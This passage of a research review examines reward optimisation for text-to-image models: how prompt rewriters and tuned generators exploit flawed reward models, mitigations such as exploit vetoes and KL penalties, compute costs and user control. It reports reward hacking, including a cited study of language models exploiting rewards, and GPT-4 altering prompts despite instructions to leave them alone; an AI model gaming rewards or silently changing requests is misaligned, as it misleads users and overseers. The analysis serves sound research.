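HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor, which Promptist and many later systems train on, did worse than chance. Prompt rewriters and tuned generators exploit these weaknesses differently.

### Stock phrases and lost details

A rewriter can raise an aesthetic score by adding the same style words to every prompt. Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* by appending 13 fixed phrases, including "dramatic lighting" and "trending on artstation", to each prompt. On Lexica prompts, the list raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images by 0.53, compared with 0.48 for Promptist. It also beat Promptist on DiffusionDB, but not on COCO photo captions. Much of what Promptist learned from its reward could therefore be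 achieved with a fixed list that ignores the request.

Prompt rewriters can also drop part of the request. To measure this, Ye and colleagues turned each prompt into a scene graph, which lists its objects (with attributes, as in "gold crown") and the relations between them. Object recall is the share of the objects that vision models find in the image, and relation recall is the share of the relations.

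| Prompt sent to the generator | Aesthetic gain | Object recall | Relation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt plus fixed phrases | 0.53 | 89.5% | 59.6% |
| Promptist | 0.48 | 89.6% | 61.3% |
| BeautifulPrompt | 0.57 | 85.7% | 39.9% |
| StruPO without its structural reward | 0.68 | 89.2% | 61.1% |
| StruPO | 0.63 | 91.8% | 69.6% |

BeautifulPrompt, which writes a whole new prompt, scored higher on looks than the fixed phrases but lost a third of the relations. It again lost a third with FLUX.1-dev, a stronger generator. In one published example, several rewriters dropped or altered a character's black hair, and some changed the subject itself. A global measure such as CLIP similarity can miss such changes. For example, if the user asks for a tiger with a crown, an image of a tiger without one can still score well.

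StruPO, Ye and colleagues' own system, uses the scene graph both as an input and as a check. Its editor deletes, reorders and inserts words, and the generator draws three images from each edited prompt. One vision model rates its confidence that each object is present, and another checks each relation in a crop around the two objects. The reward is

$$r=0.6\,r_{\text{structure}}+r_{\text{aesthetic}}+5\,r_{\text{CLIP}},$$

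averaged over the three images. GRPO then compares four edits of the same prompt.

Removing the structural term raised the aesthetic gain by only 0.05 and lowered relation recall by 8.5 points, so faithfulness took little away from the aesthetic gain. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the aesthetic gain was 0.69 and the average of the two recall figures was still 79.6%, compared with 80.7%. Restricting the editor to local changes also mattered, because relation recall fell to 58.4% when it could write freely, even with the structural reward.

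The recall figures come from the same vision models as the training reward, so they probably overstate StruPO's advantage. Fifteen annotators found a smaller advantage, judging StruPO's image more faithful than Promptist's for 36% of prompts, less faithful for 27% and equally faithful for the rest. StruPO's lead grew from 6 percentage points for prompts with one relation to 16 for those with three or more. A scene graph also represents counts, negation and mood poorly. On prompts of at least 40 tokens, reinforcement learning lowered relation recall from 71.4% to 61.9%, so the check did not prevent drift on the prompts with the most detail to preserve.

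### What a tuned generator learns to draw

When training changes the generator, the exploit is visible in the images. Hong and colleagues trained the token-based generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. Training on HPS produced bright, oversaturated colours, and the HPS score began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the object detector produced plain scenes with centred objects, which are easy to detect. Distorted and merged objects appeared with every reward, including the combination of HPS and the detector.

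The style of the images drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The generator in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* moved towards anime and added people who were not in the prompt, because its reward model gave such images higher scores. FLUX.2-dev, trained on a different preference model, moved towards photorealism even when the prompt specified a cartoon, and added garbled text.

Reward gradients may make exploits easier to find. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL and DRaFT produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and suggests that direct access to the reward's gradient is the cause. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a remedy consistent with this explanation, perturbing the reward model's weights and inputs during training so that the generator cannot exploit a narrow peak in the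 score. But policy gradients, which use only the score, also led to noisy images in He and colleagues' experiments, so withholding the reward's gradient does not by itself prevent exploits.

The images for a prompt also become more alike. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain this by grouping the possible pictures into kinds, such as front views and side views. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, training changes its share at the rate

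$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big).$$

Suppose front views earn an average reward of 0.6 and side views 0.5. The ratio of front to side views then grows as $e^{0.1t}$, so even this small difference eventually eliminates side views. The reward scores each image separately and does not measure variety. Zhang and Liu found some loss of variety even in a model trained with a KL penalty.

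### Checking for known exploits

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop particular exploits by having a vision-language model answer questions about each picture. They trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts. Their preference model learned from about five million votes on Arena, a site where people compare images without knowing which model made them.

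Training on preference alone made the images follow the prompt less and less closely. Ban and colleagues therefore added a checklist of what each prompt requests, with 18 questions on average. With this checklist, the generator began adding extra objects to make the requested ones easier to recognise. For a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also drew a solid wooden horse. A further checklist penalised unrequested additions, but only for prompts that call for strict adherence.

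They then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring exploits, each of which required its own kind of check:

- **Garbled text** is visible in a single image, so the judge simply answers whether the picture is free of it.
- **Drift towards photorealism** is hard to judge from one image. The judge sees the tuned model's picture beside the frozen model's picture for the same prompt and chooses the more photorealistic one, in both orders. This check applies only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

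A detected exploit cancels any positive preference score. If $z$ is the standardised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a check fails and 0 otherwise, training uses

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0).$$

The veto lowers the reward for an attractive picture with garbled lettering from +1.5 to 0, while an ugly one stays at −0.8. Passing a check adds nothing to the reward, so the generator cannot gain reward by satisfying the detectors. When Ban and colleagues instead added the checks to the reward as an ordinary bonus, the win rate over the original model was 53%, compared with 63% for the veto.

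The table shows win rates over the frozen FLUX.2-dev, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

| Training reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% |
| The same, plus the check on additions | 64.2% |
| The same, plus vetoes for the two exploits | 63.5% |
| Average of the last two models' LoRA weights | 66.0% |

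The vetoes changed which prompts the model won without raising the overall win rate. More of its wins came from clean text and faithfulness, which made averaging the two models worthwhile.

In blind votes on Arena, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the preference and checklist rewards, and to 1,202 with the averaged model. The 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. These votes are much better evidence than a model judge's scores, but the last 12 points are within the margin of error, and the model trained with vetoes has no separate rating. The votes therefore support the combined reward more clearly than they support the exploit checks. Ideogram 4's rating rose from 1,204 to about 1,224 after training without the vetoes.

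The checks also cover only exploits that someone has already noticed. Another round of training could produce a different one, and developers would have to inspect the failures again and write a new question.

### What broader remedies cost

A KL penalty doesn't require a list of exploits, but it also slows legitimate learning. He et al. measured this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on the GenEval reward. Training did not use HPSv3, and diversity is the average distance between image features, multiplied by 100.

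| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The penalty preserved quality and variety but lowered the GenEval score by 0.13. Flow-GRPO eventually reached 0.95 with a penalty, so the drawback is probably mostly longer training.

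GARDO reduces this drawback by penalising only suspicious images. An image's suspicion score is its rank on the training reward minus its average rank on two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. For example, an image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 20% on the others gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. It also periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, so that the penalty does not keep pulling the generator back to its starting point.

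To encourage variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. This gives less credit to a good image that resembles another, without rewarding a bad image for being unusual.

On GenEval, GARDO matched the reward of unpenalised training, but its HPSv3 score ended slightly below the original model's. GARDO detects exploits through disagreement between scorers, which works only if the other scorers give the flawed image a lower score. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetic predictor usually scored the flawed image higher. Resetting the reference may also let small changes accumulate. In a longer run on rendered text, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

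*DiverseGRPO* rewards variety directly. It groups the images for a prompt by visual similarity and adds a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n_k$ is the size of the image's group. With 20 front views and 4 side views, the square root is 1.10 for a front view and 2.45 for a side view. Unlike GARDO's multiplier, this bonus can also help a poor image. The method also keeps the model close to the original in the early denoising steps, where most variety arises, and leaves the later steps free. The ordinary KL penalty does roughly the opposite. It is weaker in the early steps because it divides by the noise variance, which is largest then.

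*DiverseGRPO* increased the perceptual distance between images by 14 to 19% across three combinations of generator and reward, without lowering any reported quality score. However, the baseline had no KL penalty, so the experiment does not show an improvement over this standard safeguard. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists a more specialised remedy, DisCo, which penalises similar faces within one picture.

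Training on several rewards helps only if they cover different faults. DiffusionNFT's mixture of rewards worked well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but when Ban and colleagues applied it to FLUX.2-dev, the trained model beat the original in only 29% of comparisons. Hong and colleagues added a scorer for structural flaws, which the existing reward missed. The scorer is a vision-language model whose instructions they optimised using about 200 example images, and it scored the sound image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The oversaturated colours may have inflated the earlier aesthetic score.

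GRPO can amplify scoring errors because it divides each image's distance from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a group with CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 to one with scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both produce advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, though the differences in the second group may be noise. The paper's alternative raises each image's distance from the mean to a power above 1, which shrinks small differences relative to large ones. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval after training with this change and 0.54 after training with standard DanceGRPO. The untuned model scores about 0.66, so the change mainly kept training from lowering the score. Prompt rewriters trained with GRPO use the same division and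 should have the same weakness.

### Whether a frozen generator is safer

Prompt optimisation leaves the generator untouched, so every image is still one that the original generator would draw from some text. This rules out new kinds of visual damage, but the text can drift far from what the user asked for. Unlike freezing the generator, a KL penalty on a tuned generator discourages such drift, because it compares the tuned and original models' images for the same prompt. A rewriter's KL penalty applies to its wording, and changing one word can change the subject of the picture.

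| Failure | Does freezing the generator prevent it? |
|---|---|
| New noise patterns and distortions | Yes, though the generator's existing defects remain |
| Damage to requests that bypass the rewriter | Yes |
| Oversaturated colour or an unwanted style | No, the rewriter can ask for them |
| Unrequested people or objects | No, the rewriter can add them |
| Garbled text | Only partly |
| Near-identical images | Only partly, since a rewrite can fix the same details every time |
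| Missing objects and relations | No |

Freezing the generator only partly prevents garbled text, because a rewriter can still add a shop sign without saying what is written on it. According to FLUX.2's official instructions for rewriters, which Ban and colleagues reproduce, leaving the text unspecified makes the model produce gibberish. Freezing also avoids tying the generator to the wording of its training prompts.

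Ye and colleagues ran a rare comparison of prompt editing and generator tuning with the same reward. They used StruPO's reward and training prompts to update Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPOK. The tuned generator had a slightly higher aesthetic gain than StruPO (0.66 against 0.63) but lower relation recall (64.7% against 69.6%). This favours the prompt editor, but StruPO had an extra 80 GPU hours of supervised training and received the scene graph as an input, while DPOK is a method from 2023. The tuned generator also kept more relations than the version of StruPO trained without the structural reward (61.1%). In this experiment, rewarding the requested relations preserved them better than freezing the generator did.

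A clearer advantage of prompt optimisation is that people can read the result. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) optimised the system prompts of language models against exploitable rewards. The resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the unwanted behaviour while preserving legitimate gains. The paper did not test image generators, but the same approach might work on *PEvolve*'s library of rewriting rules, which are also written as text. It would be harder to apply to a trained rewriter such as Promptist, which stores what it has learned in its weights. A user can delete "trending on artstation" from one rewritten prompt, but the rewriter may add it again to the next.

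## Cost, user control and coherence compared

A developer who tunes a generator's weights pays for the tuning once, before release. A service with a prompt rewriter pays for a language-model call on every request, and one that searches for a better prompt also pays to generate the images it rejects. Which approach is cheapest depends mainly on how many requests the generator will handle before a newer one replaces it.

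### Who pays, and when

| Method | Before use | For each request | When a new generator arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update | One training run | Nothing extra | Train again |
| Trained rewriter | One training run | A language-model call | Reuse the rewriter or retrain it |
| Prompt search | Nothing | Tens to thousands of images | Nothing |
| Joint training | One run that updates two models | A language-model call, if the rewriter stays in use | Train the generator again, and perhaps the rewriter |

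Training a rewriter can be cheap, as with RePrompt's 48 GPU-hours, but PromptEnhancer's reinforcement learning took at least 400,000 images.

A tuned generator runs as fast as the original because developers can merge a LoRA into the weights. Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on an A100 GPU, with and without Flow-GRPO's training.

Rewriting a prompt can take longer than generating the image. In *PE-OPSD*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) report that the generator Z-Image took 9.7 seconds per image on its own, 19.0 seconds with the seven-billion-parameter PromptEnhancer, and 43.7 seconds with the 32-billion version. The relative increase is smaller when generation itself is slow. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) reports 99.4 seconds per image for a model built on Bagel that reasons and plans a layout before drawing, about 14% more than Bagel needs without reasoning.

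Each extra round of refinement adds time. In *EmoFeedback²* (2025), a system for making images that convey a chosen emotion, generating eight images takes 11 seconds on one GPU. Judging them and rewriting the prompt takes another 9, so each further round adds 20 seconds. Users can stop as soon as they see a picture they like.

### A break-even example

Suppose training takes $H$ GPU-hours and saves $s$ GPU-seconds on every request compared with some alternative. Training has paid for itself after

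$$M=\frac{3600\,H}{s}$$

requests. Bhatnagar works this out for best-of-16 selection with a vision-language model as the chooser. That takes 28.7 seconds, compared with 1.75 for one image from the trained model. The owner of Flow-GRPO's code repository puts its GenEval training at about 2,000 GPU-hours, so

$$M=\frac{3600\times 2000}{28.7-1.75}\approx 267{,}000 .$$

If a successor replaces the generator after six months, the service needs about 1,500 requests a day to break even. Bhatnagar also cites a newer method that reaches a similar GenEval score in about 90 hours on H100 GPUs. If each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, the newer method takes 270 A100 hours and breaks even at 36,000 requests.

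The other rows of the table apply the same formula to other published figures.

| Alternative to training | Extra GPU time per request | Break-even at 2,000 GPU-hours | Break-even at 270 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three images, with a person choosing | 3.5 s | 2.1 million | 278,000 |
| Seven-billion-parameter rewriter | 9.3 s | 773,000 | 104,000 |
| Best of 16, with a model choosing | 27 s | 267,000 | 36,000 |
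| 32-billion-parameter rewriter | 34 s | 211,000 | 29,000 |
| Search over 1,600 images, as in RATTPO | 47 min | 2,600 | 350 |

These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- **Equal GPU time.** An hour on one kind of GPU counts the same as an hour on another, except for the H100 conversion.
- **Rewriter speed.** The delay measured with Z-Image also applies to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the rewriter occupies a whole GPU. A service that rewrites many prompts at once would pay less per request, which would push the break-even point further away.
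- **One image per rewrite.** If users draw four images from each rewritten prompt, training has to serve four times as many images to pay off.
- **Free extras.** The rewriter is already trained, and neither a person's time nor the scoring in RATTPO's search costs anything. Each searched image takes 1.75 seconds, although RATTPO's own experiments used a much faster generator.
- **One successful run.** The developer knows the right settings in advance.
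- **Equal results.** Each alternative produces images as good as the trained model's.

The last two assumptions are the weakest. On position prompts, even best-of-16 falls far behind the trained model, so there is no break-even point. Finding good settings can also take far more compute than the final run. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports about 90,000 GPU-hours for its main results, which cover three generators and several methods and rewards, and about 140,000 for all its experiments.

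An individual artist who needs 300 pictures would never recover the cost of training, but can avoid that cost by downloading tuned weights if someone has already released them.

### Cheaper training

Generating images takes much of the training time, and many of them do little to improve the generator because their scores are close to the group's average. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates rough drafts first and uses full precision only for the useful ones.

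1. They convert a copy of the generator to FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits, and draw 96 rough images for a prompt in six steps each.
2. A reward model scores the drafts, and the system keeps the starting noise of the 12 best and the 12 worst.
3. The 16-bit generator redraws those 24 images from the same noise in ten steps, and training uses only the redrawn versions.

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise largely decides an image's layout, so the rough and full versions rank in nearly the same order. Training became unstable when the researchers used the rough images themselves. Their algorithm, DiffusionNFT, uses the images as targets, so the generator learned to copy the defects.

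The table gives seconds per training step on eight B200 GPUs, compared with drawing all 96 images in 16-bit precision.

| Generator | Drawing, 16-bit only | Drawing, two stages | Whole step, 16-bit only | Whole step, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 184 | 79 | 274 | 169 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 451 | 187 | 691 | 427 |
| SANA | 65 | 46 | 95 | 76 |

Drawing images became up to 2.4 times faster, but updating the weights took as long as before, so the whole step became at most 1.6 times faster. Li and colleagues also reached the reward of ordinary DiffusionNFT training 1.9 to 4.6 times sooner. This gain is larger than the speedup per step, probably because choosing from a bigger pool also helped. All the scores come from reward models of the kind used for training. Taking extremes from 96 images may also select more of the reward model's mistakes, so human judgements would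 be a useful check.

*OP-GRPO* saves work by reusing old images. Flow-GRPO discards every image after one round of training, including rare successes on hard prompts. OP-GRPO stores the best image for a prompt, along with its denoising path, and later puts it into a group with newly drawn ones. The stored image came from an older version of the generator, so training multiplies its contribution by

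$$w=\prod_t\frac{p_{\text{now}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{then}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} ,$$

where $p_{\text{now}}$ is the generator at the start of the current update and $p_{\text{then}}$ is the version that drew the image. If the old version was twice as likely to take that path, the image counts half. In the last few steps the sampler adds almost no noise, so a tiny difference between the two versions changes the ratio enormously. OP-GRPO therefore has the current generator redraw those steps.

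On average, OP-GRPO needed 34.2% of Flow-GRPO's training steps to match its final performance. After 1,020 steps it scored 0.88 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Each group contains at most one stored image, so a step takes about as much compute as before and the saving comes from needing fewer steps. If the same saving applied to the 2,000 GPU-hours above, the break-even point against best-of-16 would fall to about 91,000 requests. Raising the share of old samples to 25% sped up learning further but made training less stable and could cause it to diverge.

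The compute saved also depends on the reward. *FlowAWR* (2026) reports 36% fewer GPU-hours per update than Advantage Weighted Matching when training on GenEval, but no saving when training on HPSv2.1.

### Moving a rewriter to another generator

A developer who switches generators has to repeat a weight update, but can keep a prompt rewriter as long as the new generator can read its text. In *AdaPilot*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested how well a rewriter works with a new generator. Their agent, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, writes a prompt, looks at the image, and either revises the prompt or stops. They trained it using GRPO, with Qwen-Image-2512 as the frozen generator.

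The reward combines the quality of the final image with a bonus for steady progress. If the first image scores $Q_1$ and the last scores $Q_n$, the bonus is $(Q_n-Q_1)/(1-Q_1)$, but only if every image scores higher than the one before. Scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 earn a bonus of 0.6, and scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 earn none.

The researchers then used the agent, without retraining, on FLUX.2, LongCat, Ovis and Z-Image. Average scores rose for all four, but by different amounts. They did not train a separate agent for each generator, so the experiment does not show how much better a dedicated agent would do. PromptRL's rewriter was tested against that baseline on two new generators, and it kept more than half of the gain. AdaPilot also takes a lot of computation to run, since a request can require several images and several calls to the agent.

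Lin and colleagues go the other way and move a rewriter's effect into one generator's weights. During training, the generator being trained receives the user's prompt $c$, while a slowly updated copy of it receives the rewritten prompt $c'$. At each of the $K$ steps on the first model's own denoising path, training reduces the gap between their predictions:

$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\,\big\|v_\theta(x_{t_k},t_k,c)-v_{\text{copy}}(x_{t_k},t_k,c')\big\|^2 ,$$

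where $\omega_k$ sets how much each step counts. Afterwards the generator works from the short prompt alone, at its original speed. The table gives GenEval scores, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the rewriter.

| Generator | Original | Original with rewriter | Retrained, no rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Z-Image | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

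The generators were retrained on GenEval-style prompts, which probably explains some of their lead over the rewriter. They also improved on T2I-CompBench++, which was not part of the training, with Z-Image rising from 0.53 to 0.58. In a human comparison on Z-Image-Turbo, raters preferred the retrained version to the original 66% of the time for fidelity to the prompt and 58% for looks.

This method removes the rewriter's running cost, but it also removes the text that a user could have read and corrected.

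### What users can see and undo

| Change | Can the user read it? | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter that the user runs | Yes | Yes |
| Rewriter inside an online service | Only if the service shows the new prompt | Only if the service offers a way |
| Tuned weights in an online service | No | Only if the service still offers the original |
| Tuned weights that the user downloads | No, except by comparing images | Yes, with a separate LoRA or a copy of the original |

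A user can delete an unwanted phrase from a visible prompt, even with a commercial generator that accepts only text. With tuned weights, the user has to notice a tendency in the pictures and ask for something else. Such requests did not stop the tuned FLUX.2-dev from drifting towards photorealism.

Weight changes persist, which is useful when everyone should benefit from them. People who write short prompts get better images without learning how to prompt, and a safety measure stays in place when someone skips the prompt rewriter. However, anyone who has the weights can still train the change away.

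Models that reason before they draw can offer some of the same control as a visible rewriter. The interface in *Think, Plan, Paint* shows the reasoning as the model writes it, so users who spot a misunderstanding can stop the model without waiting for the picture. The plan is only a partial guide to the result, because the drawing stage may not follow it.

Many users never see the rewritten prompt. By default, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 API sent each prompt to GPT-4, which usually added detail, and then generated the image from GPT-4's version.

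### An experiment with hidden rewriting

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how such rewriting affected people with a definite picture in mind. In December 2023 they showed each participant one of 15 target images and asked them to copy it as closely as possible, making at least ten attempts within 25 minutes. Each participant earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,893 people in the analysis to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. No participant knew which system they were using or that it might rewrite their prompts.

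The researchers drew ten images from every prompt and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target. DALL-E 3 without rewriting beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164, a modest 0.19 standard deviations. To find out where this came from, they also ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. With $Q(m,p)$ for the average similarity when model $m$ draws from the prompts $p$ written by one group,

$$Q(3,p_3)-Q(2,p_2)=\underbrace{Q(3,p_2)-Q(2,p_2)}_{0.0084}+\underbrace{Q(3,p_3)-Q(3,p_2)}_{0.0079}.$$

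Using the old prompts with the better model accounts for 51% of the gain. The other 49% comes from people changing how they wrote prompts for it. Their prompts were 24% longer, and they were more likely to refine an earlier prompt than to start again. These longer prompts made no significant difference when used with DALL-E 2.

With GPT-4's rewriting, the advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank to 0.0069, so rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the better model (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning. Participants could see that a picture was wrong but not that the error came from words they had not written, which probably made it harder to correct.

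Copying an image is about the hardest test a prompt rewriter could face, because every invented detail moves the picture away from the target. The result therefore applies best to users who already know what they want, such as a designer matching a sketch. Someone who wants "a cosy café" with no particular café in mind may welcome the additions. The researchers could only instruct GPT-4 to leave prompts alone in the other DALL-E 3 group, and it still changed some of them, so rewriting may have done more harm than the comparison showed.

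The systems are three years old, and GPT-4 had no training on which rewrites worked with DALL-E 3, so current rewriters may do less damage. Recent human studies do not settle this, because they mostly ask raters to compare finished images. Lin and colleagues, for example, had raters judge images on fidelity and looks, not on whether users could get the image they wanted. No one appears to have repeated the copying experiment with a current generator, or tested whether showing users the rewritten prompt would restore the lost gain.

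### Do combined methods make more coherent images?

An image is coherent if its parts agree with one another and with the whole request. For a prompt requesting a red bench and a blue umbrella, an image that shows both is still incoherent if, for instance, the umbrella's handle ends in mid-air or the objects cast shadows in different directions. A flawless image of the bench alone is also incoherent because it leaves out the umbrella.

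Wu and colleagues include "more cohesive and context-aware outputs" in their definition of multimodal methods, but they give no measurement or citation to support this claim. The evidence has to come from later experiments, which cover one half of coherence much more than the other.

Agreement with the whole request is the easier half to measure. GenEval 2 scores each element of a prompt, and Lin and colleagues report both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of these scores. The geometric mean falls more when a single element fails. If four elements score 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.56. On Z-Image, the geometric mean rose from 0.306 to 0.404 with the rewriter and to 0.406 with retraining. The two methods thus helped about equally, although only the retrained model had been trained on similar prompts. The comparison does not include the combined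 method, in which the retrained generator would receive rewritten prompts.

PromptRL and UniGRPO do include a combined method, which trains the text and image sides together. It scored highest overall in both papers, but UniGRPO's lead over the best single-stage run was only about 0.02. Their benchmarks measure objects, lettering, preference and the match with the prompt. A picture with contradictory shadows could still score well on most of these, so the results support at most the second half of the claim.

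The AdaPilot experiments come closer to the first half, because they report scores for realism and physics that the agent's training did not use. Averaged over six datasets, Qwen-Image scored 32.4 for realism and 41.8 for physics, compared with 40.9 and 53.2 with AdaPilot. AdaPilot changes only prompts, but some of the difference may come from the generator, since the named baseline is Qwen-Image and the agent trained with the later Qwen-Image-2512. A more informative test removed parts of the system. On the long prompts of DPG-Bench, realism was 44.4 without the agent, 39.1 with an untrained agent and 52.4 with the trained one. Rewriting the prompt alone can therefore make images more or less realistic, depending on how well it is done.

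In the same comparison, the jointly trained T2I-R1 scored 19.2 for realism and 27.4 for physics, well below plain Qwen-Image. The gap may reflect the base model, since T2I-R1 was built on the older Janus-Pro, so this is not good evidence against joint training either. Flow-GRPO had similarly low scores and may have had the same disadvantage.

A direct test would compare changing the prompt, the weights, or both, using the same generator and training budget. Raters would first look at each picture without the prompt and mark any parts of the scene that contradict each other. They would then read the user's original request and mark what was missing or wrong. The two scores should stay separate, because a prompt rewriter could improve the first score by turning a difficult request into an ordinary scene.
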